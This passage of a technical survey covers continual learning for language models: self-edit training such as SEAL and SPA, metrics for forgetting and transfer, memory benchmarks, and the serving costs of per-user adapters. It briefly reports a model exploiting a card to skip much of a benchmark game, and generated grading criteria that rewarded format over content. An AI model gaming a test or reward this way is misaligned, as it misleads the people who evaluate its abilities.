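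In each round, the program tries five self-edits for each of 50 passages. It keeps the best one per passage, discards the updated models, and fine-tunes the original model on the 50 it kept so that it writes more lists like them. SEAL is a form of meta-learning, like TTT-E2E, because it has an outer update as well as inner ones. Each inner update teaches a model one passage, but SEAL's outer update teaches it how to write study material.

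The value of a self-edit depends on the model that trains on it. If the model already knows what Northfield makes but not that the company is now called Calder, a list of facts about its products gets no reward and a list about the new name gets a high one. Once the model has learned the name, the second list gets no reward either, so rewards measured on last week's weights may be wrong for this week's. SEAL deals with this by using the current model to write and score new self-edits in every round.

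Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO and PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but training was unstable. They switched to a simpler method called ReST-EM, which is filtered imitation: sample several self-edits, drop the ones that didn't help, and fine-tune on the rest. The reward comes out of a whole fine-tuning run and a graded test, so the program can't calculate how it would change with each weight. ReST-EM treats it as a constant, which gives this gradient:

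gradient = −(1/NM) · Σ_i Σ_j r_ij · ∇ log p(SE_ij | C_i)

N is the number of passages, M the number of self-edits per passage, and p the probability that the model writes self-edit SE_ij after reading passage C_i. The reward r_ij is 1 if the self-edit helped and 0 if it didn't. Failed self-edits therefore drop out of the sum, leaving ordinary fine-tuning on the successful ones. This is easy to run, but the model learns nothing from how a self-edit failed.

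### Results on one passage and on 200

Zweiger and colleagues tested the method on 200 new passages with 974 questions. In one test, the model learned one passage at a time. In the other, it trained on material from all 200 together, with five self-edits per passage.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement | 39.7% | 41.0% |
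| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is about seven questions, which is better treated as a tie, though still impressive for a model with 7 billion weights. With 200 passages, SEAL beat the same model without training in writing its own data by only 2.8 points.

A better prompt improved results as much as reinforcement learning did. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 49.3% on single passages when asked for a long list of implications, and 49.4% when asked to rewrite the passage in a few different ways. Both scores were above SEAL's headline figure of 47.0%, which came from reinforcement learning with one of the weaker prompts. Reinforcement learning then raised the rewriting prompt's score to 55.6%. Zweiger and colleagues tried five prompts, and two rounds of reinforcement learning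 added between 6 and 11 points to the scores of four and 2.5 points to the fifth.

### Results on puzzles

In SEAL, the model can also choose how to train. For ARC puzzles, Akyürek and colleagues had picked the transformations and training settings by hand. SEAL's model switches four kinds of transformation on or off and sets the learning rate, the number of passes, and whether the loss covers all tokens or only the answer. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The model solved none of the puzzles when it was given the examples in context without training.

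These figures come from a very small test that favoured the model. Llama 3.2 1B was trained on 11 puzzles and tested on 8 new ones, with five self-edits for each new puzzle, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and a single configuration chosen by hand solved all eight. The model could therefore do well by learning one good configuration and repeating it. The experiment shows that reinforcement can find workable settings, but it gives little evidence that the model adapts them to each puzzle.

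### What the training loop costs

Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the program has to fine-tune a model and then test it, whereas a reward based on human preferences usually needs a single pass through a model. In each of two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested five self-edits for each of 50 passages, running every self-edit three times and averaging the results. The 750 runs in each round took about six hours on two H100 chips.

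A developer pays this cost while teaching the model to write self-edits. Afterwards, each new passage needs only the writing and the fine-tuning.

### Fixed prompts with much more text

*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the reinforcement learning is worth the effort. Its method uses seven prompts written by people, asking for such things as key concepts, case studies, a discussion between two readers and an explanation in the style of a teacher. The same Qwen model that SEAL used writes the texts and then trains on them. The researchers generated up to 3,200 texts for each of SEAL's 200 passages, about 120 million tokens in all, and gave every method the same number of tokens.

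| Method | Accuracy at 120 million tokens |
|---|---|
| SEAL | 74.2% |
| Rephrasing | 86.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 89.6% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% |
| SPA | 91.3% |

The model scored 91.4% with the passages in its context, so SPA put nearly everything the model could use from them into its weights. SEAL was ahead when there were only a few texts per passage, but it fell behind once there were about 27. Tang and colleagues found that SEAL's texts had become repetitive. A standard compression program shrank them 19-fold, compared with about 4-fold for SPA's. Reinforcement learning had taught the model one good way of writing study material, which is useful for writing five texts but leads to redundant material when the model writes thousands.

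Tang and colleagues report that SEAL reaches 58.2% accuracy with five texts per passage, well above the 43.8% in the June 2025 paper. SEAL may therefore be stronger at its original scale than the earlier table suggests, but even 58.2% is far below what simple rephrasing achieves with more text.

SPA uses about 600,000 tokens of generated text per passage. If each of the editor's corrections needed as many, forty corrections a week would require about 24 million.

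### Forgetting over a series of self-edits

Training on 200 passages together does not test how a model handles corrections that arrive over time. Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model eight passages in sequence, keeping each update before making the next. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. They suggest adding a penalty for forgetting to SEAL's reward, which has none.

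Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, added one. In their system, SCoL, the model reads a passage and names up to ten of its own layers to update. The program attaches LoRA adapters to those layers only, trains them, and computes

reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average drop in accuracy on earlier passages

With λ at 1, an update that scores 0.6 on the new passage but lowers scores on the old ones by an average of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 given to an update that scores 0.5 and does not lower the old scores. During training, the program tries ten choices of layers for each passage and keeps the best update, so the model that chooses layers for the next passage already contains all the earlier changes. After 50 passages, the program goes back to the starting model and trains it to prefer the choices that got higher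 rewards.

On a stream of Wikipedia passages, SCoL learned the new passages better than sequential fine-tuning did and retained more of the earlier ones. It needs the old passages only during training, to measure forgetting. Wang and colleagues report that the layers chosen for updating tend to have high Fisher information, which is surprising because elastic weight consolidation allows such weights to change very little.

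### What people still decide

Yang's dissertation sets three requirements for a continually self-improving AI. The AI must keep adding knowledge to its weights without catastrophic forgetting, generate training data that improves it beyond what human data can, and choose its own learning algorithm. SEAL attempts part of the second requirement. The model wrote the text it was trained on, but people chose the passages, wrote the prompt, fixed the update method and supplied the test questions.

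*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gave the model more of these choices. Qwen3-8B wrote its own instructions for making training data and set its own learning rate. It stayed below 30% when it had no record of earlier attempts. Given a file of the best and worst instructions so far, it began at 4.4% because it had picked far too high a learning rate, then recovered to a peak of 45.1%. SEAL's rewriting prompt scored 50.3% in the same setting before any reinforcement. By the last round, the model's proposed instructions were almost identical, another case of reinforcement narrowing what a model tries.

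Reinforcement also lowered the rewriting prompt's score here, to 40.7% after four rounds. Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training data and used a newer model that had already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning. Either change could explain why their result differs from SEAL's.

The need for test questions is a more serious limit, since an editor's corrections don't come with any. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in its context. One version of SCoL needs no questions. It rewards an update for making the new text more probable and penalizes it for making earlier texts less probable. Wang and colleagues found that this version did better than summaries and sequential fine-tuning at answering questions about long documents. But a model can learn to predict a text without being able to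 use the information in it, so this reward may favor the wrong updates.

Other 2026 systems have the model write its own practice questions. In *TTSR* (2026), one copy of a model acts as a teacher, examines where the student's reasoning failed and writes variations on those questions. The teacher gets the highest reward for questions that the student seems to answer correctly about half the time.

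*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) trains models on clinical tasks that they generate themselves, using scoring criteria that a model also writes. A 27B model improved by only 1.8 points this way, but by 14.2 points when the system also found and repaired flaws in the criteria. The method also worked when a frozen 9B model filled every supporting role, so the repairs don't require a stronger teacher. Writing tasks such as discharge summaries benefited most, because the original criteria had tended to reward the right format regardless of content.

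An editing assistant that wrote its own exercises could run into the same trouble. It could easily test itself on the new name of a guest's company. But it might score transcripts higher for clean, fluent sentences, and so learn to cut the hesitations that the editor wants to keep.

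## Measuring whether a model has learned, beyond how little it forgets

Researchers usually score continual learning from a table. They train a model on several tasks in turn, and after each one they test it on all of them. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) defined three of the standard scores, and later work added forgetting. Let R(i,j) be the accuracy on task j after training on task i, T the number of tasks, and b(j) the accuracy on task j before any training. Then:

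average accuracy = mean of R(T,j) over all tasks

backward transfer = mean of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over all tasks but the last

forgetting = mean of (best earlier score on j) − R(T,j) over all tasks but the last

forward transfer = mean of R(j−1,j) − b(j) over all tasks but the first

Suppose the transcript assistant trains on guests' company names, then on house style, then on choosing clips, with these invented results:

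| | Names | House style | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| After training on names | 80% | 35% | 20% |
| After training on house style | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| After training on clips | 60% | 85% | 50% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, 65%. Backward transfer compares that row with each task's score right after training on it. Names fell by 20 points and house style rose by 5, so backward transfer is the mean, −7.5 points. Forgetting is measured from each task's peak score instead, which for names was 90%, so it is 12.5 points. Forward transfer is 7.5 points, the mean of the 5 points house style had gained and the 10 points clips had gained before the assistant trained on either.

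The 2017 paper measured b(j) on a network with random weights. For a language model, it makes more sense to measure it on the released model. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead defines forward transfer as the advantage over a separate model trained only on the new task. On a series of image tasks, elastic weight consolidation, which protects old weights, scored 0.17 points by this measure, so it made new tasks almost no easier. The paper's own method scored 6.1.

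### A frozen model scores perfectly on forgetting

A model that never changes has the same numbers in every row. Its forgetting is zero, which is better than the assistant's 12.5 points, even though it has learned nothing.

Average accuracy shows that the frozen model hasn't learned if it started out weak. In the example, it would score 20%, against the assistant's 65%. But a stronger frozen model that starts at 75% on all three tasks and stays there would beat the assistant on average accuracy too. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) also reports average learning accuracy, the mean score on each task right after training on it, to measure how much a model can learn. The stronger frozen model still scores higher on this measure, with 75% against the assistant's 70%. The difference in learning shows up only after subtracting each model's starting score, which gives a rise of 45 points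 for the assistant and none for the frozen model.

None of these scores depends on how much teaching a model needed. An assistant that learns a style rule from five corrections might get the same score as one that needs five hundred. *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (2020) adds the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a model improves early. If one model scores 20%, 80% and 90% at three successive checks and another scores 20%, 30% and 90%, their averages are 63% and 47%.

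### When the loss falls and the answer stays wrong

Much of the evidence for test-time training is a lower loss on text. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lower loss means that a model can recall what it read. They gave Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights a sentence containing an invented access code, took one gradient step on a LoRA adapter, removed the sentence and asked for the code. The loss on the correct answer fell by about 0.5 to 0.7 for the direct question, but none of the models produced the code in any of 48 attempts, whether the question was direct, reworded or delayed.

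The two results are compatible because the loss can fall without changing the model's answer. A fall of 0.7 doubles an answer's probability, but if that probability only rises from 1% to 2%, the model still gives a different answer.

With a stronger update, the smallest model gave the code 35 times out of 48, and 26 times when the question was reworded. But its success on unrelated prompts dropped from 141 of 144 to 14 of 144. A table covering only the taught tasks would have made this update look successful, so it also needs columns for abilities the update was not meant to change.

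One gradient step is a weak way to teach a fact, and self-distillation has done far better, so the experiment is better evidence about the measure than about what weights can store. Song and colleagues also sorted 24 papers into three levels by what their tests support. They put TTT-E2E at the lowest level, adaptation to the text at hand, and SEAL at the middle one, where there is some evidence that information has moved into the model. The top level requires a fact, preference or correction, perhaps stated only once, to change later behaviour after the original text is gone. Most of the evidence they reviewed did not reach this level.

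### Inferences, reversed questions and outdated facts

After learning that Northfield is now called Calder, the assistant should also know Calder's former name. It should use the new name when someone asks for an introduction to the guest without mentioning any company. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests whether a model can combine a new fact with what it already knew, use the fact when a question only implies it, replace an outdated belief, and recognize what it still doesn't know.

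According to *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), models often fail to apply facts edited into their weights to questions that take several steps. Putting the facts in the context window is not a complete remedy either, since the same paper finds that a model that reads both an outdated statement and its correction often repeats the outdated one.

*RAG or Learning?* (2026) tests models on facts that keep changing, and finds that plain retrieval and several learning methods all struggle. Song and colleagues found something similar with corrected access codes. After the single gradient step, the model gave neither the old code nor the new one in any of 72 cases. A simple external memory that overwrites old entries gave only the new code in 68. But ordinary keyword search never ranked the current entry first in a set of 24 cases that had both an old and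 a current entry.

MemoryAgentBench, from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), includes a part called selective forgetting. It gives a system information in pieces, including statements that contradict earlier ones, and checks whether the system uses the later version. The other parts test retrieval, learning a task from the conversation, and understanding long texts. Long-context models, retrieval systems and commercial memory products all had substantial trouble when they had to update their memory.

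Tests of simple recall, by contrast, have become too easy to distinguish good systems from better ones. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval, a test of what a chat assistant remembers from earlier sessions, using a store outside the model. Swapping in eight different language models changed the score by at most 3.4 points. A weight update that only lets a model recall what a user told it would therefore match what an external store already does well. *MemoryArena* (2026) presents a harder test, in which an agent needs information from earlier sessions to complete later tasks.

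### Whether experience raises the score

One way to test learning over time is to run an existing benchmark as a sequence. *Evo-Memory* (2025) does this with mathematics contests, science questions and interactive tasks, and tells the model whether each answer was correct. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, objects to this approach in a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). He argues that contest writers make their problems independent, so solving one does little to help with the next, and a flat score may only mean that there was nothing to learn. The objection is weaker for Evo-Memory's interactive tasks, where a method that worked once may work again.

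*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sequences of tasks, each with a hidden pattern that a system can discover only through experience. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing column names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes format, and part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other sequences include fixing bugs in one codebase, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against opponents with exploitable habits.

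Each system runs through a sequence twice, once with its memory intact and once with a reset before every problem. The difference is its gain, which the researchers divide by the room left for improvement:

normalized gain = (reward with memory − reward with resets) / (maximum reward − reward with resets)

A system that earns 0.40 with resets and 0.55 with memory gains 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. A strong model that learns nothing scores zero, so this measure exposes any frozen model that keeps no notes. These are some of the averages over the six sequences:

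| System | Normalized gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4 with Mem0, which stores and retrieves memories | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history in context | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.60 |
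| GPT-5.4 with ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for ACE, which cost the most and gained little, but Mem0 tied with the full history on the same model at the same price. Mem0 leads on gain, 22.4% to 18.9%, in the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, whose figures differ somewhat from the paper's. The sequences are also short, from 12 to 120 problems, and a full history might do worse over the thousands of problems that a person handles in a job.

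Some failures look elementary. In the sales task, an agent forecast too high, switched to a lower figure, learned that it was too low, and went back to the first figure. The researchers also measured the gain on the first problem after a change, which depends on carrying old lessons over, separately from the gain on later problems, where fresh feedback helps. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain on the first problem, suggesting that it carried over little of what it had learned.

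No system in the comparison changes its weights. Asawa attributes this partly to a shortage of GPUs, but also doubts that many current weight-updating methods could learn well enough for realistic tasks. According to the paper, researchers have instead evaluated such methods on text loss, inserted facts, or new tasks with ready-made training sets.

### A board game, ten times over

The models in that comparison date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones appear to learn better from their own notes. Epoch AI, a research group, has AI agents repeatedly play the opening five days of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game with 21 objectives. An agent can take notes during and between playthroughs, and only its last two playthroughs count. In July 2026, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported flat scores over 30 playthroughs. Newer models outscored older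 ones only because they started higher. Even a guide written by an experienced player added just 2 to 3.5 objectives.

Epoch AI then began comparing each model's best score at the end of ten playthroughs with its best score in a separate run of only two, where it had to do well immediately. In July, the differences were around zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored five objectives higher in the longer run in one setting, and other frontier models scored two or three higher. Frontier models now score above the median human on average.

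Some of the rise in total scores came from GPT-6 Astra working out how to exploit a card that let it skip much of the game, as the best human player had also done. Epoch AI has since banned the card, because finding one shortcut is a narrower achievement than learning to play well.

An outside audit by Generality Labs concluded that the test may measure continual learning but elicits too little of it from the models. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI chose not to make the agents reorganize their notes, since keeping good notes is part of the skill. The human comparison is also imperfect, because only thirteen people finished and their learning scores compare early and late games in the same run. A player who used the first games to explore would therefore seem to have learned more. Still, few other tests of this kind have any human baseline.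 The agents' weights stayed fixed throughout, so their gains are a baseline for weight-updating methods to beat.

### Feedback, and skills kept as text

Several other benchmarks test whether agents can save skills, usually as written instructions, and reuse them. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five streams of 100 subtasks, ordered so that earlier skills should help with later ones, and compares agents that keep their skills with agents that do each subtask separately. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) finds that repeated rounds of learning help mainly when feedback comes from outside the agent. Agents that revised their skills using only their own judgement stopped improving, and on open-ended tasks the learned skills could make results worse. Choosing a good clip is an open-ended task, so the assistant would probably need the editor's judgement as well as its own.

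Giving an agent more stored experience doesn't always improve its performance. In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave agents records of their earlier attempts. This helped only to a limited extent, because much of the material was irrelevant and the records used up the context window. The paper calls this experience replay, but the method only puts old examples into the prompt, without any training.

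Unlike Asawa's similarly named benchmark, *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether a model can learn from a text in its prompt. Experts wrote its 1,899 tasks around information that models would not have seen in pretraining. Without the texts, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks. That makes the benchmark a promising test for weight updates, too. A model could study a text, lose access to it and then attempt the tasks, and almost any success would have to come from the update. The tasks include following unfamiliar rules and procedures as well as recalling facts.

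### The zero for long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides general intelligence into components, one of which is storing new long-term memories. The tests for this component include naming a person met yesterday, summarizing the end of a novel draft from the day before, and applying a user's preferences. GPT-4 and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 0% on it.

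*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives linking new information a weight of 40, remembering the gist 30 and remembering exact details 30. Both models score zero on all three. The paper argues that strength in one area should not make up for a missing ability in another when calculating an overall score. An ordinary average of 100, 100 and 0 is 67, but a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking the root, is zero. How much a lack of memory lowers a model's overall score therefore depends partly on which average is used.

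The zeros can't show which method would best fix the problem. A chatbot with saved notes could now do several of the examples too, so a later model might score well without updating its weights.

### Notes and retrieval on the same budget

To justify changing a model's weights, a method has to outperform a frozen copy of the same model that can use a file of notes, a search system or a long context. Song and colleagues ask researchers to give both models the same information and questions, and to report the training steps, memory, delay and context length each one uses.

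The number of tokens each method may use can change the result. SPA, the method with seven fixed prompts, would generate about 24 million tokens a week to teach the assistant forty corrections. The complete six-month record of transcripts and corrections is only 780,000 tokens, so a frozen model could read all of it about thirty times a week with the same number of tokens. It could use those readings to improve its notes, look for contradictions or check a draft against past corrections. Comparing SPA with a frozen model that reads the record only once would understate what the frozen model can do.

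An adapter can also take up far more storage than the facts it holds. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) describes a 10.4-megabyte adapter that holds 188 bytes of facts, making it about 58,000 times the size of the text. Such an adapter uses no space in the context window, so it may be worthwhile for facts that people ask about constantly. But every change to a fact requires retraining the adapter, and the system still needs a way to pick the right adapter for each question.

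*Where Should a Document Live* (2026) compares cartridges, LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning at equal storage. It also measures their running times and how much they damage the model's mathematics, coding and general knowledge. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on four kinds of change. No method was best on all four. Distillation worked well for slow trends, and reinforcement learning during use worked well for separate new facts. The reinforcement learning result is surprising, given Charlie O'Neill's experience at Baseten, where he found that reinforcement learning adds little knowledge.

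A fair comparison should also include systems that combine notes with weight updates. *Position* (2026) argues that notes and context should handle new information at first, and that occasional weight updates should later add the information that has lasted. This would keep the context from growing without limit and require fewer risky updates. The assistant could follow the editor's new rule from its notes on Monday and train on it only if the rule was still in force a month later.

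*Cortex* (2026) introduces a testbed suited to such updates, in which a model must add, revise or suppress facts, procedures and general behaviour. The updates come singly, in batches or in sequence. After each one, the model must apply the change to new cases without access to the original text, and keep its unrelated abilities.

### What the 2025 proposals tested

Among the main proposals of 2025, only the sparse memory experiments included a thousand or more sequential updates, about as many corrections as the editor makes in six months, and they covered only facts. None of the proposals below compared its updates with a frozen model that could use the same total budget for notes.

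| Proposal | Largest model | Longest stream | Updates in sequence, and kept? | Facts or skills tested | Strongest baseline omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | 3 billion weights | One text of 128K tokens | In sequence, but discarded after each text | Text prediction, finding a passkey | Retrieval from the text |
| Hope, as converted Llama models | 8 billion | Two languages, or up to 150 categories | In sequence, with no test in a new session | Translation, sorting texts | Replay |
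| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 1,824 document chunks | In sequence and kept | Facts | Retrieval |
| Cartridges | 8 billion | One textbook of 484,000 tokens | Kept, but not in sequence | Facts, translation | Retrieval at equal total cost |
| Thinking Machines' on-policy distillation | 8 billion | One set of company documents | Kept, for a single cycle | Facts, following instructions | Retrieval from the documents |
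| SEAL | 7 billion | Eight passages | In sequence and kept, though the main tests were not sequential | Facts, and puzzles with a smaller model | Plain rephrasing with much more text |

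## What it costs to give users or tasks their own weights

The experiments so far updated one model at a time. A company with a million users like the editor would have to store, load and update a million sets of weights, and would be responsible for what each had learned.

### Why shared weights are cheap

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read nearly all the weights from memory. With 8 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 16 gigabytes. An A100 chip reads about 2 terabytes a second, so this takes about 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes much less time, so the chip can read each weight once and apply it to many users' tokens.

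In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) measured the time saved by serving many users at once. Producing one token for one user took 11 milliseconds, and producing one token for each of 32 users took 13, or about 0.4 per token. With longer texts, the time rose from 17 milliseconds for one user to 34 for 32 users, probably because the chip must also read the keys and values stored for each user's text.

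If those 32 users each had a full private copy of the weights, the chip would have to read 512 gigabytes per step instead of 16. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so it could not hold all the copies.

### Storing and loading a million versions

LoRA adapters are much smaller. A rank-16 adapter covering every large weight matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million weights and takes up 84 megabytes. The table compares this with the other designs, assuming the company stores each user's weight changes.

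| Stored for each user | Size | For a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of an 8B model | 16 GB | 16 petabytes |
| MLPs in the last quarter of its blocks, as TTT-E2E updates | 2.8 GB | 2.8 petabytes |
| Memory slots changed by 1,000 corrections, at 500 slots each | up to 1 GB | up to 1 petabyte |
| Cartridge with 2,048 entries | 0.3 GB | 300 terabytes |
| Rank-16 adapter | 84 MB | 84 terabytes |
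| Six months of transcripts and corrections as text | 3 MB | 3 terabytes |

The memory-slot figure uses the slot size in Lin and colleagues' much smaller model, and the TTT-E2E figure assumes that the design would work at 8 billion weights.

Text takes the least disk space but the most chip memory. Each token takes up more than 100 kilobytes once the model processes it, so the editor's full record would fill over 100 gigabytes. Even a page of notes, about 600 tokens, takes as much chip memory as the adapter. An adapter stays the same size however much text it was trained on, which is the best economic argument for putting a user's history into weights.

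An adapter also loads quickly. A common connection between a server's main memory and its chip carries at most 32 gigabytes a second, so an adapter takes about 3 milliseconds to load and a full copy of the model takes half a second. Chen and colleagues put a typical decoding step at around 30 milliseconds, so an adapter can load while the chip is working on other users' tokens, but a full copy would take about 17 steps.

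### The cost of an update

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a post from September 2025, counts the multiplications needed for an N-by-N matrix of weights. Running the model takes N² multiplications per token. Training adds a backward pass, which takes another N² to send the gradient to earlier layers and N² more to compute the weights' own gradients, so a training step takes three times as many multiplications as running the model.

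LoRA skips the last part, because the original weights stay frozen, and needs only a little extra work for its two thin grids:

full fine-tuning: 3N²

LoRA with rank R: 2N² + 6NR

With N = 4,096 and R = 16, LoRA needs 67% of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. The saving in memory is much larger. In a typical setup, full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which comes to 128 gigabytes for an 8B model. LoRA needs 16 gigabytes for the frozen weights and less than 1 gigabyte to train the adapter. Both methods also need memory for intermediate results.

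The editor's assistant reads about 30,000 tokens a week. On a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, one LoRA pass over them takes about 2.4 seconds, so four such chips could handle a million users. But a single pass over raw text teaches a model very little. SPA, the method with seven fixed prompts, would generate about 24 million tokens for the same week's corrections. Training on those takes 32 minutes on one chip for each user, or 3,200 chips running constantly for a million users, not counting the chips needed to generate the text. Making a new cartridge every week, at 30 minutes on eight chips, would take about 24,000 chips for the same million users. The amount of study material a method needs affects the total compute far more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

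### Many adapters over one base model

The usual way to run a single adapter is to add it to the original weights, so that it costs nothing extra. With many users, this produces many full copies. Servers therefore keep the two parts separate:

output = xW + xAB

x is the token's representation, W is the shared grid, and A and B are the user's thin grids. The server computes xW for everyone in one large multiplication and then adds each user's xAB. In the 4,096-wide example, computing xAB takes less than 1% as many multiplications as computing xW.

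Adapters that differ between users are awkward to run on a chip because they cannot join the same batched multiplication, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes. Early systems launched a separate operation for each request, which left the chip mostly idle, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). Punica introduced a routine that gathers the A and B for every request and runs them together. In 2023 it served 12 times as many tokens as the systems then in use, and added 2 milliseconds per token.

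*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) saves chip memory by keeping all the adapters in the server's main memory and copying over only those that the current requests need. The copied adapters share one pool of chip memory with the stored keys and values. The pool is divided into small pages so that pieces of different sizes don't leave unusable gaps. On one A100, S-LoRA handled 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Running a separate copy of the model for each adapter, with the adapter merged into its weights, handled 2.04 requests a second with five adapters and ran out of memory with 100.

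Speed hardly falls as adapters are added because the chip works on only a limited number of requests at once, however many users there are. These adapters all had rank 8. In a run that mixed ranks from 8 to 64, speed fell by 10% as the number of adapters rose from five to 2,000.

Inference software such as vLLM and SGLang now serves many adapters as a standard feature, and recent work reduces the extra time and memory this takes. *EpiLoRA* (2026) reports that existing adapter code adds 1.9 to 3.0 milliseconds per token on an H100 when serving one request at a time. Its own code adds 0.4 milliseconds, which leaves the model 9 to 14% slower than with no adapter. The advantage shrinks as a batch mixes more adapters. *LoRAForge* (2026) compresses trained adapters, because dozens or hundreds of them on one chip take up memory that is also needed for users' stored text. *LoRazor* (2026) stops using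 the adapter partway through an answer.

Adapters take more memory in mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now prefer, because each expert needs its own thin matrices. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, report that a rank-64 adapter takes 0.21 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B and 6.18 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer. A hundred gigabytes can therefore hold 474 of the first but only 16 of the second. They also tested 256 adapters for Mixtral 8x7B on eight chips. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory, the slowest 5% of requests waited minutes for their first token. InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to separate machines that all copies of the base model share, which let the system handle about three times as many requests within the same time limits.

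These tests use adapters that never change, and they leave out two kinds of extra work for the server. Servers save computation by storing the keys and values of a long prompt that many users share, but users with different adapters can't share them because each adapter produces different keys and values. The server also has to reprocess a user's stored conversations whenever that user's adapter changes.

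### How much an adapter can learn

Thinking Machines compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 512, choosing the best learning rate each time, and found that they learn equally well under two conditions. The adapter has to cover all the layers, especially the MLPs, and the data must not contain more information than the adapter can hold. An adapter on the attention layers alone did worse than one on the MLPs with about the same number of weights. Large training batches also reduced LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning.

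One user can easily meet the second condition. A network can store about 2 bits per weight, and learning a typical text perfectly takes about 1 bit per token. The rank-16 adapter can therefore hold roughly 84 million bits, about a hundred times what the editor's 780,000 tokens contain. Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, because each attempt yields a single reward, or about one bit. A rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

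Baseten (2025) found the same pattern in a commercial task, writing up clinical notes. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, while adapters of ranks 1 and 4 performed worse.

Thinking Machines measured how well the models learned the new material, so its results don't establish that 26 weekly updates to one adapter would go as well. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave differently structured weights even when their scores match. Still, an adapter's size is unlikely to stop it from learning an editor's preferences.

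### One shared model, updated every few hours

Cursor avoids the cost of private weights by giving everyone the same new ones. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), explain how the Tab model learns from users who accept or reject its suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

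0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 20% chance loses 0.05. Training therefore pushes the model to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Nearly all the improvement came from dropping suggestions that users would have rejected. That makes the tool less distracting, but it is a narrow kind of learning after deployment.

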